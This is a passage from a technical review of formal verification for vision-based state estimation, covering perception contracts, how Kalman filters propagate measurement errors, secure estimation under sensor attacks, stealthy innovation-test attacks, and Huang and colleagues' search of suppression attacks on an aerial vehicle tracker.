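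*Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models* describes connecting the generator to the controller and analysing the two as a single network. This suits network verifiers well because the combined network takes a handful of numbers as input instead of thousands of pixels. Engineers don't have to write down the geometry of the scene, and the images can include dirt, wear and other details that a polygon model leaves out.

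The weakness is that the generator is learned too. A verifier can prove that the controller behaves well for every image the generator can produce, but a real camera may take an image that the generator cannot produce. Estornell and colleagues say this is why such methods may not yield true outer bounds, and they extend the objection to other learned image models. If the training photographs contain no skid marks, the generator may never draw any, and the proof then doesn't cover a runway that has them.

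An engineer could enlarge the set by allowing a small pixel change around every generated image, but would then have to show that real images lie within that distance of a generated one. A finite collection of photographs cannot establish this for every image the camera will take. Splat scenes have a milder version of the same weakness, because their geometry ensures that nearby camera positions produce consistent views.

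The choice between these models depends on which kind of error is easier to rule out. A surveyor can check runway markings against their standard dimensions, and a technician can calibrate the camera, but no comparable measurement can establish that a trained generator is complete. However, a geometric model of bare polygons may represent the markings exactly and still be wrong about nearly everything else in the image.

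### Perception contracts

Engineers can avoid modelling images by writing a separate requirement for the perception network, called a perception contract. It specifies which outputs the network may give in each true state, based on what the rest of the system needs.

In a simple case, the robot drives towards a wall at 2 metres per second and brakes when it estimates the distance at 3 metres. It needs 1.4 metres to stop and must stay at least 0.5 metres from the wall. If the contract is that the estimate never exceeds the true distance by more than 30%, the true distance when braking starts is at least 3/1.3 = 2.31 metres. The robot then stops at least 0.91 metres from the wall, so it is safe whenever the contract holds. Because this argument doesn't refer to pixels, it remains valid if the developers replace the network with another that satisfies the same contract.

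The contract also allows larger errors at greater distances, where camera-based estimates are less accurate. A fixed limit of 0.6 metres would be just as safe for braking at 3 metres, but the network might violate it at 30 metres, where a large error does no harm.

The difficult part is showing that a network satisfies its contract. According to *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models*, existing work does this by conformal prediction, by systematic abstraction, or by searching for counterexamples and revising the contract. The paper criticises the resulting guarantees as probabilistic and hard to combine into a guarantee for the whole system.

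That criticism seems to apply to the evidence rather than to the idea. Checking the 30% limit on recorded drives shows engineers how often the network met it under similar conditions, while proving it with an image model establishes it for every image the model can produce. The braking argument is the same in both cases, but the confidence in its premise differs, and a proof about the wall is only as strong as the weaker of the premise and the argument.

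For a tracker, the contract would limit how far each accepted detection may lie from the car's true position. It would also have to state when the network may report no detection, since missed frames widen the gate, the region in which the tracker accepts detections.

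## Carrying a perception error through the filter

A verified network or a perception contract bounds the error in a single measurement. The filter combines many measurements, so an engineer still has to work out how far their errors can shift the estimate. For a linear Kalman filter that accepts a measurement at every step, the exact answer takes a few lines of algebra.

### The deviation between two runs

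Take two runs of the same filter on the same scene. The clean run receives the measurements zₖ, and the disturbed run receives zₖ + dₖ, where dₖ is the error that the disturbance adds. Substituting the prediction into the update gives

sₖ = (I − Kₖ H) F sₖ₋₁ + Kₖ zₖ

s̃ₖ = (I − Kₖ H) F s̃ₖ₋₁ + Kₖ (zₖ + dₖ)

Subtracting the first line from the second, and writing Dₖ for s̃ₖ − sₖ, leaves

Dₖ = (I − Kₖ H) F Dₖ₋₁ + Kₖ dₖ

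From here on, D and d have these meanings instead of their earlier ones. The length of Dₖ is the deviation that Huang and colleagues limit in their two properties. They leave out biased measurements, which this recursion covers.

The process noise cancels because the car brakes and turns the same way in both runs. The camera noise is also the same, so zₖ is identical in both lines. The runs share one gain because the covariance equations contain no measurements. *Model-Free Generative Stealthy Attacks on Safety-Critical Vehicle Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) relies on the same two facts to analyse attacks on vehicle sensors. It also describes a case in which the vehicle's true state diverges even though the filter's error equation remains stable. This can happen when a robot steers by its own estimate, because a wrong estimate changes where the robot goes.

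With the one-dimensional filter and its steady gain of 0.618, the recursion is

Dₖ = 0.382 Dₖ₋₁ + 0.618 dₖ

The coefficients add to 1, so each new deviation is a weighted average of the old deviation and the added error. If the added error never exceeds 2 pixels and the deviation starts at zero, the deviation never exceeds 2 pixels either. An error of exactly 2 pixels in every frame produces deviations of 1.24, 1.71, 1.89 and 1.96, which approach 2 without passing it.

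When the disturbance stops, each step multiplies the deviation by 0.382. A deviation of 30 pixels shrinks to 11.5, 4.4, 1.7 and then 0.6, so it is below 1 pixel after four steps. Larger deviations take longer. With a deadline of five steps, this filter recovers to within 1 pixel from any deviation up to about 123 pixels.

With Q = 0.01, the gain is only 0.095. Four frames with a 2-pixel error then move the estimate by 0.66 pixels instead of 1.96, but a 30-pixel deviation takes 35 steps to fall below 1 pixel. A permanent 2-pixel error still eventually shifts the estimate by the full 2 pixels.

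These limits are distances from the clean run. The distance from the car's true position also depends on the process noise, which no longer cancels. If the car departs from the motion model by at most 1 pixel per frame and the total measurement error is at most 2 pixels, the estimate eventually stays within 0.618 × 1 + 2 = 2.62 pixels of the car.

### Position and velocity together

A filter that also estimates velocity can amplify measurement errors. Suppose the car's acceleration varies randomly from frame to frame with variance 1, and R is also 1. The gain then settles at 0.75 for position and 0.5 for velocity. Writing p and v for the deviations in position and velocity, the recursion becomes

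pₖ = 0.25 pₖ₋₁ + 0.25 vₖ₋₁ + 0.75 dₖ

vₖ = −0.5 pₖ₋₁ + 0.5 vₖ₋₁ + 0.5 dₖ

An error of 1 pixel in a single frame has the following effect, which engineers call the impulse response:

| Frames since the error | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position deviation | 0.750 | 0.313 | 0.047 | −0.043 | −0.044 | −0.022 | −0.006 |
| Velocity deviation | 0.500 | −0.125 | −0.219 | −0.133 | −0.045 | 0.000 | 0.011 |

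Because the recursion is linear, the deviation at any step is the sum of the responses to all earlier errors. An attacker who may add an error of at most δ pixels per frame maximizes the position deviation by choosing each error's sign so that all the responses have the same sign. The largest possible position deviation is therefore 1.23δ, where 1.23 is the sum of the absolute values in the position row, continued indefinitely.

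When each measurement can be off by up to δ = 2 pixels, the position estimate can be off by 2.46 pixels. A constant error of 2 pixels produces a deviation of only 2.00 once the filter has settled, so a test with constant errors would miss the larger deviation. Errors of −2 pixels in four frames followed by +2 in the next three produce a deviation of 2.45, because the car first seems to fall behind and then to jump ahead.

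If a verifier stores separate limits for position and velocity at every step, those limits are much looser. For δ = 2, they settle at 4 pixels and 6 pixels per frame, while the exact values are 2.46 and 2.09. As with interval propagation through a network, separate limits allow combinations of position and velocity deviations that no sequence of errors can produce.

Data association uses the predicted position, so the velocity deviation adds to the position deviation. In the worst case, the prediction is off by 1.92δ, or 3.8 pixels for δ = 2.

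Recovery is also less regular. If the position starts 30 pixels off and the velocity is correct, the position deviations over the next five steps are 7.5, −1.9, −3.3, −2.0 and −0.7 pixels. After the second step, the position is within 2 pixels of the clean run, but the velocity is off by 11 pixels per frame, so the next prediction is off by 13 pixels. Checking only the position at that step would wrongly suggest that the tracker had nearly recovered.

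### Missed detections, gates and wrong cars

The recursion assumes that both runs accept a measurement of the same car in every frame. If the disturbed run misses a detection that the clean run accepts, only the clean run makes a correction, and

Dₖ = F Dₖ₋₁ − Kₖ yₖ

Here yₖ is the clean run's innovation, the gap between its measurement and its prediction. It contains process noise and camera noise, so the noise no longer cancels. In the one-dimensional filter, one miss alone can cause a deviation of up to 2.00 pixels. The gains also differ in the next frame, 0.724 in the disturbed run and 0.618 in the clean run, which adds another term, 0.106 yₖ, to the recursion.

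When both runs miss the same frame, no measurement update shrinks the deviation, so it follows Dₖ = F Dₖ₋₁. In the last example, three missed frames after the second step would increase the position deviation from 1.9 to 35.6 pixels.

A gate makes the response discontinuous, since a slightly larger error can cause an accepted detection to be rejected. In the position-and-velocity filter, the innovation has a standard deviation of 2 pixels, so a gate of two standard deviations extends 4 pixels each way. Added errors of at most δ change the innovation by up to 2.92δ, of which δ comes from the current detection and 1.92δ from the prediction. With δ = 1, the disturbed detection is guaranteed to pass the gate only if the clean innovation is at most 1.08 pixels. Under the noise model, this holds for about 41% of frames.

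Widening the gate to 6.92 pixels would ensure that the disturbed run accepts every detection that lies within 4 pixels in the clean run, but it would also admit more neighbouring cars. With the original gate, even a proof that the output of the aerial tracker's position network shifts by at most one cell (3 pixels) would be too weak, because the innovation could change by 8.8 pixels.

When the tracker selects the wrong car, the error depends little on the network's accuracy. If the other car is 12 pixels away, dₖ is about 12 even when the network has located both cars perfectly. The tracker may then keep selecting that car, and the deviation will grow as the cars move apart. A proof for the whole tracker therefore has to account for which detections the tracker might select.

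### Nonlinear filters

Many sensors do not measure a linear function of the state. The extended Kalman filter handles this by replacing the motion and measurement models with linear approximations at the current estimate. Two runs with different estimates use different approximations and therefore different gains.

The sign in the keypoint example appears 1,000/Z pixels wide from Z metres away, so it is 50 pixels wide at its true distance of 20 metres. With a predicted variance of 1 square metre and a measurement variance of 1 square pixel, a filter that predicts 25 metres corrects its estimate to 20.5 metres, while one that predicts 15 metres corrects its estimate to 18.6 metres. The two 5-metre errors shrink to 0.5 and 1.4 metres, whereas a linear filter would shrink them equally.

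A poor starting estimate can have a worse effect. If the filter predicts 50 metres with a standard deviation of 30 metres, the approximation is far too flat, so the update overshoots and places the sign 24 metres behind the camera. Kaur, Zhou and colleagues (2025) note in *Stability of Jordan Recurrent Neural Network Estimator* that convergence guarantees for the extended Kalman filter are only local, and that a very inaccurate starting estimate can prevent convergence.

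An engineer can verify such a filter by bounding the approximations over a range of estimates and then proving that the estimate stays in that range. The resulting limit holds only for deviations that start inside the range, so it does not guarantee recovery from an arbitrary error.

### Set-based observers

A set-based observer replaces the single estimate with a set that must contain the true state. It moves the set forward with the motion model, enlarges it by the largest possible process disturbance, and intersects it with the set of states that could have produced the measurement.

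Suppose a robot's position is between 8 and 12 metres, and the robot may move up to 1 metre in either direction before the next image. The predicted set is then 7 to 13 metres. A position measurement of 12 metres with an error of at most 2 metres allows 10 to 14, so the robot must be between 10 and 13. If the two sets did not overlap, at least one of the assumptions would be false, and the filter could flag the result as unreliable.

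If a measurement is missed, the observer skips the intersection and the set grows by 1 metre on each side, but the guarantee still holds. If several detections are plausible, the observer can keep the states allowed by any of them, although the number of separate pieces in the set may multiply from frame to frame.

The measurement set requires a bound on the true error, which local robustness does not provide. The certified pose set from *Perception with Guarantees* can serve as the measurement set. It takes about two seconds to compute, but the observer can account for the delay by intersecting it with the set stored from when the camera took the image, then propagating the intersection to the present.

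A set-based observer gives more pessimistic estimates than a Kalman filter because it allows for the largest error in the same direction every time, while a Kalman filter assumes that extreme errors are rare and tend to cancel. In six dimensions, the exact intersections also become complicated, and software usually has to enclose them in simpler, larger shapes, which makes the estimates more pessimistic still.

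### Several sensors, some of them wrong

A set-based observer gets no usable information from its only sensor if an attacker can make that sensor report any value. With several sensors, the robot may still be able to recover its state despite the attack, a problem called secure state estimation. *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks* (Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi, 2012) gives the basic condition for a linear system without noise. The attacker controls up to q sensors, always the same ones, and the robot does not know which. The robot can always recover its state if and only if every two different states would produce different readings on more than 2q sensors over the observation period.

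Suppose instead that two states differ on only 2q sensors. The attacker can then make q of those sensors report what the second state would produce. The readings are now consistent with either state and q corrupted sensors, so no algorithm can tell which one is correct. For example, suppose four sensors measure the same position, and two report 10 while the other two report 16. If two sensors may be corrupt, either value could be right. With three sensors and at most one corrupt, a value that two sensors agree on must be right.

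The total number of sensors does not determine whether a robot can tolerate a corrupt one. A robot with a camera and a satellite receiver for position and a wheel sensor for speed cannot tolerate one corrupt sensor, even though it has three. Two states with the same speed but different positions give different readings only on the camera and the receiver, and the condition requires more than two sensors to differ. A third position sensor would help, but a second wheel sensor would not because it measures only speed.

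Equivalently, the state must remain observable after any 2q sensors are removed. *Sparsity in control problems* (2026) points out that checking this takes combinatorial time and that recovery is impossible if more than half of the sensors are under attack. The requirement also rules out recovery when exactly half are under attack. *State Reconstruction Under Malicious Sensor Attacks* (2025) nevertheless reports accurate reconstruction with half or more of the sensors corrupted, under certain conditions. The two claims are compatible if those conditions exclude some attacks, such as one in which all the corrupt sensors report the same false position.

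Even when the robot cannot identify the true state, it may be able to narrow down the candidates. *Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (2025) explains that only finitely many states remain plausible if the state is still observable after any q sensors are removed. The robot with the camera, receiver and wheel sensor meets this weaker condition for q = 1. If the camera indicates that a wall is 10 metres away and the receiver indicates 16 metres, the robot can brake as if the distance were 10 metres.

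Noise makes even uncorrupted sensors disagree slightly, so a simple majority vote no longer works. In *Secure State Estimation*, Mishra, Shoukry and colleagues (2015) run a separate Kalman filter for every group of sensors that could be the uncorrupted ones. For each group, they check whether every sensor's average squared difference from the group's estimate is about as small as the noise model predicts. They use the estimate from a group that passes.

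That group may still include a corrupted sensor, but it must also include an uncorrupted one, which would fail the test if the estimate were far off for long. Mishra and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the average squared error is close to or below that of a filter that uses only the uncorrupted sensors, for the worst choice of which sensors are corrupted. No method can guarantee a lower error, because an attacker can make the corrupted sensors report zero.

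For three position sensors, with the one-dimensional filter's noise values, the steady variance of the prediction is 1.264 if all three are uncorrupted. If one is corrupted, the guaranteed value is 1.366, only 8% higher. However, the guarantee applies to an average over a long window, which can hide a brief large error. The number of filters grows quickly, from 3 for one corrupted sensor out of three to 15,504 for five out of twenty. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026) describes a method based on satisfiability solving as the tractable alternative to trying every group of sensors.

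Robots with learned perception may violate the assumption that only a few sensors fail. If two cameras feed the same network, a sticker or low sun may corrupt both at once, so they count as one sensor under this assumption. The aerial tracker has a single camera and cannot tolerate even one corrupted sensor.

### Attacks that pass the innovation test

A robot with one camera can still compare each measurement with the filter's prediction. The usual test calculates yᵀ S⁻¹ y, the square of the distance used for the gate, and raises an alarm if the result exceeds a threshold. *Unmasking Stealthy Attacks on Nonlinear DAE Models of Power Grids* (2025) derives the threshold from the desired average time between false alarms. For a detection with two coordinates and one false alarm per 1,000 frames, the threshold is 13.8, a distance of 3.7 standard deviations.

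An attacker can stay below the threshold by moving the measurement along with the misled prediction. Writing Δyₖ for the change in the innovation, the deviation follows

Dₖ = F Dₖ₋₁ + Kₖ Δyₖ

The factor (I − Kₖ H), which made deviations shrink, no longer appears. Suppose the attacker shifts every innovation in the position-and-velocity filter by half a pixel, always in the same direction. Each frame then adds 0.25 pixels per frame to the velocity deviation, and after 20 frames the position deviation is 55 pixels.

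Half a pixel is a quarter of the innovation's standard deviation, so the share of frames outside the gate rises only from 4.6% to 5.2%. Even the average innovation over all 20 frames is 1.1 standard errors from zero, which is within normal variation. The filter treats the error as gentle acceleration of the car.

To achieve this, the attacker must displace the detection by 55 pixels in the last frame. A proof that the network is never more than 2 pixels off would rule out the attack and limit the deviation to 2.46 pixels. An innovation test therefore cannot replace a bound on the network's output.

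A constant measurement error is even harder to notice. In the one-dimensional filter, a permanent error of 2 pixels changes the first four innovations by 2.00, 0.76, 0.29 and 0.11 pixels, and later innovations look normal. *Sparsity in control problems* gives the general reason. If the motion matrix has an eigenvalue of 1, as F does in both examples, the measurements do not always determine the state and a constant error separately.

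*Optimal Design of Stealthy Attacks in Partially Observed Linear Systems* (2026) concludes that innovation-based detectors can always detect attacks on measurements alone. This is compatible with the drifting-car example. Such an attack must change at least one innovation, which gives the detector some evidence, but in the example that evidence is still too weak to act on after 20 frames. *Data-Injection Attacks in Stochastic Control Systems* (2017) makes a similar distinction, calling an attack strictly stealthy if no detector can do better than a random guess, and ε-stealthy if it meets a weaker condition with an adjustable limit ε.

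*False Data-Injection Attack Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) observes that some attacks escape detection however one sets the detector's design matrix, and calculates a reachable set to measure how far those attacks can push the state. *Attacks on Perception-Based Control Systems* (2022) gives conditions under which an attacker can force a camera-guided system into an unsafe region without alerting any anomaly detector. Systems that diverge quickly without control are more vulnerable, perhaps because the attacker needs only a small initial change in the innovation when F itself enlarges deviations in the recursion above.

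### Learned filters

Some developers replace part or all of the filter with a neural network. *Recursive KalmanNet* (2025), for example, augments a Kalman filter with deep learning. If a network computes the gain from the measurements, a disturbance changes the gain as well as the innovation, and the simple recursion no longer applies.

Berin-Costain, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Error Bounds for Physics-Informed Neural KKL Observers*, prove an error bound for one kind of learned estimator. A Kazantzis–Kravaris/Luenberger (KKL) observer converts a nonlinear system's state into new coordinates in which the estimation error decays at a known rate, and then converts the result back. One network learns the conversion and another its inverse. Without measurement noise, the long-run bound is

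error ≤ L r / λ + E

Here r measures how badly the first network violates the equation that defines the conversion, and λ is the slowest decay rate. L is an upper bound on how much the second network can amplify an error, and E is the largest error from converting a state and then converting it back. Berin-Costain and colleagues obtain r, L and E with the neural network verifier α,β-CROWN. For the Van der Pol oscillator, a standard nonlinear test system, the bound is 23 × 0.0077/2 + 0.023 = 0.112.

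A measurement error of up to 0.033 raises the bound to 0.685, so the certificate allows the estimator to amplify measurement errors about 17 times. For comparison, the oscillator's measured position only varies between about −2.1 and 2.1. The proof is also incomplete, because it limits the second network's amplification only on the values that the first network produces from true states, and the observer's running value generally lies slightly off that set. A complete proof would also have to cover a margin around that set.

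Kaur and colleagues study a recurrent network that computes each estimate from the previous one and the new measurement. They train a second network to act as a Lyapunov function, a measure of the error that must decrease under stated conditions, and check it with the SMT solver dReal. They add any counterexample dReal finds to the training data. In noisy simulations, the estimator had slightly lower errors than the extended Kalman filter for a pendulum (0.063 against 0.065) and much lower errors for a reversed Van der Pol oscillator (0.048 against 0.103).

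The proof establishes much less. It leaves out noise and assumes that the observed system comes to rest by itself. Under this assumption, even an estimator that always output "at rest" would have an error that shrinks to zero. For the pendulum, the certified condition guarantees a decrease only if the error is more than 10,000 times the size of the state, and the check covers only errors up to 4 in each coordinate. The guarantee therefore applies to practically no cases until the pendulum has almost stopped.

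Both studies use systems with two state variables and measure one of them directly. No work from 2025 or 2026 appears to carry a certified bound from an image network through a Kalman filter. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) and its forerunner, *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2025), come closest. They bound a network's perception error with high confidence and calculate which states the system can reach over several steps, but their model feeds the network's output to the controller without a filter. *GUARDIAN* (2026) combines network verification with reachability analysis to override unsafe commands when an attacker disturbs perception, but it does not verify a state estimator either.

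For a linear filter without a gate, an engineer can already bound the deviation in the filter's estimate by multiplying the network's certified bound by the summed impulse response. In the example above, if the network's position were proven to shift by at most 1 pixel, the filter's position estimate would deviate by at most 1.23 pixels. The aerial tracker needs a different method because it has a gate and can select the wrong car.

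## Verifying a whole vehicle tracker under missed detections

In each frame, the aerial tracker accepts one of a few detections or none, so a program can enumerate every possible choice and compute its result.

In *Practical Verification of Neural Network Enabled State Estimation System for Robotics*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2020) checked a vehicle tracker's robustness by asking whether an attacker who stays unnoticed can cause more than a minor loss of precision. They presented the work at IROS, a large robotics conference. An extended preprint from the same year also covered resilience and added two repairs to the tracker, and *Neurocomputing* published the final version in April 2024.

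### The tracker and its gate

The footage comes from a public data set recorded over Wright-Patterson Air Force Base in 2009 by six airborne cameras, which together covered about 35 square kilometres. Sun and colleagues, who tested the same tracker, used images of 12,000 × 10,000 pixels, so one pixel covers roughly 0.54 metres and a car is less than 10 pixels long. The data set has 1,025 frames, about 13 minutes of video, and half of them served as training data.

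For each frame, the software aligns the previous four or five frames with the current one and combines them into a background image. It subtracts this background to find whatever has moved. The result includes many false alarms, for example where the light has changed or where a tall building seems to shift as the aircraft moves. The window classifier discards most of these. Regions that are larger than 20 × 20 pixels or very close to another region may contain several cars or only part of one, so the software passes them to the position network.

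A person marks the starting point of the track. The filter begins with zero velocity and a large uncertainty, 30 pixels in each position coordinate and 20 pixels per frame in each velocity coordinate, which gives a first gate with a radius of about 73 pixels. The gate then shrinks as detections arrive. With the noise values that Sun and colleagues suggest, it settles at about 17 pixels and grows again when detections are missing:

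| Missed frames in a row | Gate radius (pixels) | Gate radius (metres) | Area compared with the settled gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17 | 9 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 25 | 13 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 34 | 18 | 3.9 |
| 3 | 45 | 24 | 6.8 |

Three missed frames last 2.4 seconds. If cars were spread evenly over the scene, the gate would then contain nearly seven times as many cars as before.

The attacker in this study can only suppress detections, so an attack consists of choosing which ones to remove in each frame.

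### Turning the tracker into a transition system

A labelled transition system is a set of states with the permitted moves between them. In Huang and colleagues' model, a state is the filter's estimate together with its covariance. Each state has one outgoing transition for every detection in the search range and one for skipping the update when no detection is left. Once the detection is known, the Kalman equations determine the next state.

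The model also orders the detections by distance from the prediction, because the attacker must suppress every nearer detection first. Each branch's payoff is the combined payoff of those suppressions. Huang and colleagues call the result a {PO}²-LTS, short for a labelled transition system with payoffs and partial orders.

To illustrate the branches, suppose the one-dimensional filter, with its settled gain of 0.618, predicts position 10. The tracked car is stationary at 10.5, and another stationary car is at 13, just inside the gate of 3.24. Suppressing detection of the tracked car takes 3 units of perturbation, and suppressing detection of the other takes 2.

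| Suppressed | Cost | Accepted detection | New estimate | New variance | Nearest detection in the next frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | Tracked car | 10.31 | 0.618 | Tracked car |
| Tracked car | 3 | Other car | 11.85 | 0.618 | Other car |
| Both cars | 5 | None | 10.00 | 1.618 | Tracked car |

The attack with cost 3 leaves the estimate slightly closer to the other car, so the tracker follows that car permanently, even if the attacker does nothing more. The attack with cost 5 is almost harmless, because the filter stays at its prediction and the tracker finds the original car again in the next frame.

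This model represents the neural network only by the list of detections and their payoffs, so the search does not depend on the network's size. However, the result can be no more reliable than the payoffs.

### Searching every attacked track

The algorithm starts from the original track's state just before the attack. It lists the detections near the prediction and computes the next state and the cost for each possible choice. It repeats this for every new state until the attack ends, which produces a tree. It then runs every branch to the end of the recording without further interference.

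For each finished track, the program records the combined payoff, the accumulated deviation from the original track, the peak deviation and the final deviation. It then finds the lowest payoff among the tracks that are not robust and the lowest peak deviation among those that have not recovered. For each property, it also returns a "representative" track, the acceptable track whose value is closest below the minimum, so that engineers can examine a severe case that the tracker tolerates.

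The search is exact within the model because it covers every combination of suppressed detections. It visits each node of the tree once, so its running time is proportional to the number of nodes, which grows exponentially with the length of the attack. In the one-dimensional example, every state has three branches, so there are 9 tracks after two frames and 59,049 after ten.

The scene that Huang and colleagues analyse in detail has 17 tracks after three attacked steps, or about 2.6 branches per step. At that rate, a ten-step attack would produce about 12,600 tracks and a 20-step attack about 160 million. Their experiments use attacks with at most four steps between start and end.

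Huang and colleagues prove that checking robustness in such transition systems is NP-complete. A proposed attack is quick to check by adding up its costs and deviations, but no known algorithm finds the lowest-cost damaging attack in polynomial time for every system. The journal version's abstract states the result for both robustness and resilience.

The proof translates the knapsack problem into an attack. In the minimisation form of the problem, each item has a weight and a value, and the task is to find the selection with the lowest total value whose total weight exceeds W. Each item becomes one frame that the attacker can attack or leave alone. Attacking it adds the item's value to the attack's total value and the item's weight to the deviation, while leaving it alone adds nothing to either. The attack with the lowest total value and an accumulated deviation above W is then the solution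 to the knapsack problem.

Suppose an attacker can interfere in three frames, which take 3, 4 and 5 units of effort and cause deviations of 50, 60 and 100. The tolerance is 105. The third frame gives the most deviation per unit of effort, but it falls short of the tolerance alone, and adding the first frame brings the total effort to 8. Attacking the first two frames instead causes a deviation of 110 for an effort of 7. A rule that always picks the frame with the most deviation per unit of effort can therefore miss the attack that takes the least effort, and so overstate the tracker's robustness.

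The proof lets costs and deviations take any values. In a real tracker, the road, the other cars and the filter equations restrict which values can occur together. The theorem therefore shows that no fast method works for every transition system of this kind unless P = NP, but it does not show that typical traffic scenes are hard.

An engineer who needs only the robustness minimum could also avoid searching much of the tree. The program would always extend the unfinished track with the lowest total payoff so far, and stop when the remaining track with the lowest total is finished and exceeds the tolerance. Payoffs are never negative, so no other track could end with a lower total. In the published scene, this search would finish 3 tracks instead of 17, although it would still take exponential time in the worst case.

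### One scene and its 17 tracks

The published scene has a track of 20 steps, about 15 seconds of video, and the attack covers steps 6 to 8. A track counts as robust if its accumulated deviation is at most 120, and as resilient if its final deviation is at most 1. The table lists all the tracks in order of payoff, using Huang and colleagues' numbering. Track 12 is the original.

| Track | Payoff | Accumulated deviation | Peak | Final | Robust | Resilient |
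|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | Yes | Yes |
| 10 | 3.10 | 24.75 | 14.53 | 0.01 | Yes | Yes |
| 11 | 6.81 | 530.24 | 53.65 | 53.65 | No | No |
| 9 | 9.91 | 115.58 | 26.05 | 0.06 | Yes | Yes |
| 8 | 10.62 | 20.54 | 14.53 | 0.01 | Yes | Yes |
| 16 | 11.65 | 5,467.95 | 936.98 | 936.98 | No | No |
| 14 | 11.72 | 38.89 | 22.83 | 0.01 | Yes | Yes |
| 17 | 11.82 | 2,430.17 | 220.95 | 210.13 | No | No |
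| 6 | 12.56 | 138.37 | 29.91 | 0.06 | No | Yes |
| 15 | 12.61 | 5,462.11 | 936.97 | 936.97 | No | No |
| 3 | 12.63 | 7.23 | 4.42 | 0.01 | Yes | Yes |
| 7 | 13.27 | 50.95 | 29.91 | 0.01 | Yes | Yes |
| 13 | 18.53 | 58.47 | 27.44 | 0.01 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 19.44 | 103.17 | 26.62 | 0.07 | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | 20.01 | 138.59 | 30.51 | 0.06 | No | Yes |
| 4 | 20.15 | 5,447.39 | 936.97 | 936.97 | No | No |
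| 1 | 20.32 | 529.99 | 53.65 | 53.65 | No | No |

Eight tracks exceed the robustness tolerance. The robustness minimum is 6.81, from track 11. Six tracks have not recovered by the end, and the smallest peak among them is 53.65. Tracks 5 and 6 return to the right car but stray too far on the way, so they are resilient but not robust. Every robust track in this scene is also resilient.

Huang and colleagues use the representative tracks to state their guarantees. An attacker limited to a payoff of 3.10 cannot push the accumulated deviation above 120, and a track whose deviation never exceeds 30.51 recovers. By their own definitions, both limits could be higher. The search found no attack with a payoff between 3.10 and 6.81, so in the model any payoff limit below 6.81 is safe. Likewise, every track with a peak deviation below 53.65 recovers.

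The tolerances hardly affect these results. The robustness minimum would be 6.81 for any tolerance from 24.75 to just under 530.24, because track 10 is the only attack with a lower value. The final deviations are all below 0.1 or above 50, so any resilience tolerance between those values gives the same result. The minima depend mainly on whether the tracker ends up on the wrong car.

The six tracks that fail to recover end at three distances from the original, about 54, 210 and 937 pixels, so the tracker probably ended up following one of three other cars. In tracks 1 and 11, the accumulated deviation is about ten times the peak, so the gap must have stayed close to 54 pixels, or 29 metres, for most of the remaining steps. This fits a car driving in the same direction at a similar speed. The gap of 937 pixels, about 500 metres, developed within nine seconds of the attack. Two cars normally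 separate that fast only if they drive in roughly opposite directions.

The payoff does not predict the deviation well. Track 3 has nearly twice the payoff of track 11 but the smallest deviation of all the attacked tracks. Track 9's payoff equals those of tracks 10 and 11 combined (3.10 + 6.81 = 9.91), so it may combine the suppressions from both. If it does, the extra suppression reduced the accumulated deviation from 530 to 116, which kept the track within the tolerance.

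### Why some attacks do little damage

In another scene, an attack on steps 5 and 6 hides the three detections nearest to the prediction, with a payoff of 10.47. Hiding a fourth detection raises the payoff to 20.58 and makes the filter accept the most distant detection in its search range. The deviation increases only slightly because that detection is still inside the gate.

In a third example, the tracker recovers from a one-step attack. The attack, at step 8 with a payoff of 6.49, makes the tracker accept a car in the opposite lane, but by step 12 it is tracking the original car again. Huang and colleagues explain that one wrong detection cannot reverse the estimated velocity, so the next prediction still moves in the original direction while the wrong car drives the other way and leaves the gate.

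The filter settings from the earlier study support this explanation. Once the filter has settled, a detection at the edge of the gate can change the estimated velocity by about 6 pixels per frame. A car at 50 kilometres per hour moves about 21 pixels per frame, so one such detection would not reverse its estimated direction. A car in the next lane of the same carriageway is more dangerous because it stays near the prediction for many frames.

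The resilience guarantee is difficult to use during operation. Huang and colleagues suggest that a defender could monitor the tracking and keep the peak deviation at or below 30.51. But the deviation is the distance from the original track, which the defender doesn't have during an attack, so they would need an independent estimate of the car's position.

### Whether 6.81 is a lower bound

The value of 6.81 is only an upper bound on the smallest damaging attack, because DeepFool and DeepConcolic, which supply the payoffs, may miss a smaller image change.

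DeepFool approximates the network by a linear function around the original image, moves the image to the point where this function changes the label, and repeats the step until the network's label changes. With DeepConcolic, the payoff is the smallest change among the test images that fool the network.

A small example shows how DeepFool can overestimate. Suppose a classifier has two inputs and reports a vehicle when the score

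min(4 − x₁, 6 − 2x₂)

is positive. The original image is (0, 0), where the score is 4. Near this point the score equals 4 − x₁, so DeepFool changes only x₁ and reaches the boundary at a distance of 4. But changing x₂ alone reaches the boundary at a distance of 3. The payoff would be 4, although an attacker needs barely more than 3.

A certified radius errs in the safe direction. It is a size of image change up to which a sound verifier has proved that the classifier still reports the vehicle. If rᵢ is the certified radius for detection i, mᵢ the true minimum and pᵢ the payoff from an attack, then

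rᵢ ≤ mᵢ ≤ pᵢ

The same inequalities hold when summed over the detections an attacker must suppress to produce a given track. An engineer can therefore run the tree search again, weighting each suppressed detection by its certified radius. The new minimum is a proven lower bound on the smallest total perturbation needed for a damaging attack, and the old minimum remains an upper bound.

Scaling 6.81 down is not enough, because a different track may have the lowest total of certified radii. Suppose the radii for track 11 add up to 60% of its payoff, or 4.09, but those for track 16 add up to only 30% of its payoff, or 3.50. If the other six damaging tracks have higher totals, the proven limit is 3.50. The tracker is then robust for a budget of 3 but not for a budget of 7, and its robustness between 3.50 and 6.81 is unknown. If the verifier can prove nothing about a detection, that detection's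 radius is 0, which is sound but may make the limit useless.

The sum of the radii is valid only if the attacker changes each window separately. In the video, windows overlap: two cars 12 pixels apart in the same row of the image have windows that share 9 of their 21 columns. Each window also contains four successive frames, so the pixels of one frame appear in the windows for four consecutive steps. An attacker who edits the video could use the same pixel change against several detections, and the sum would count that change more than once.

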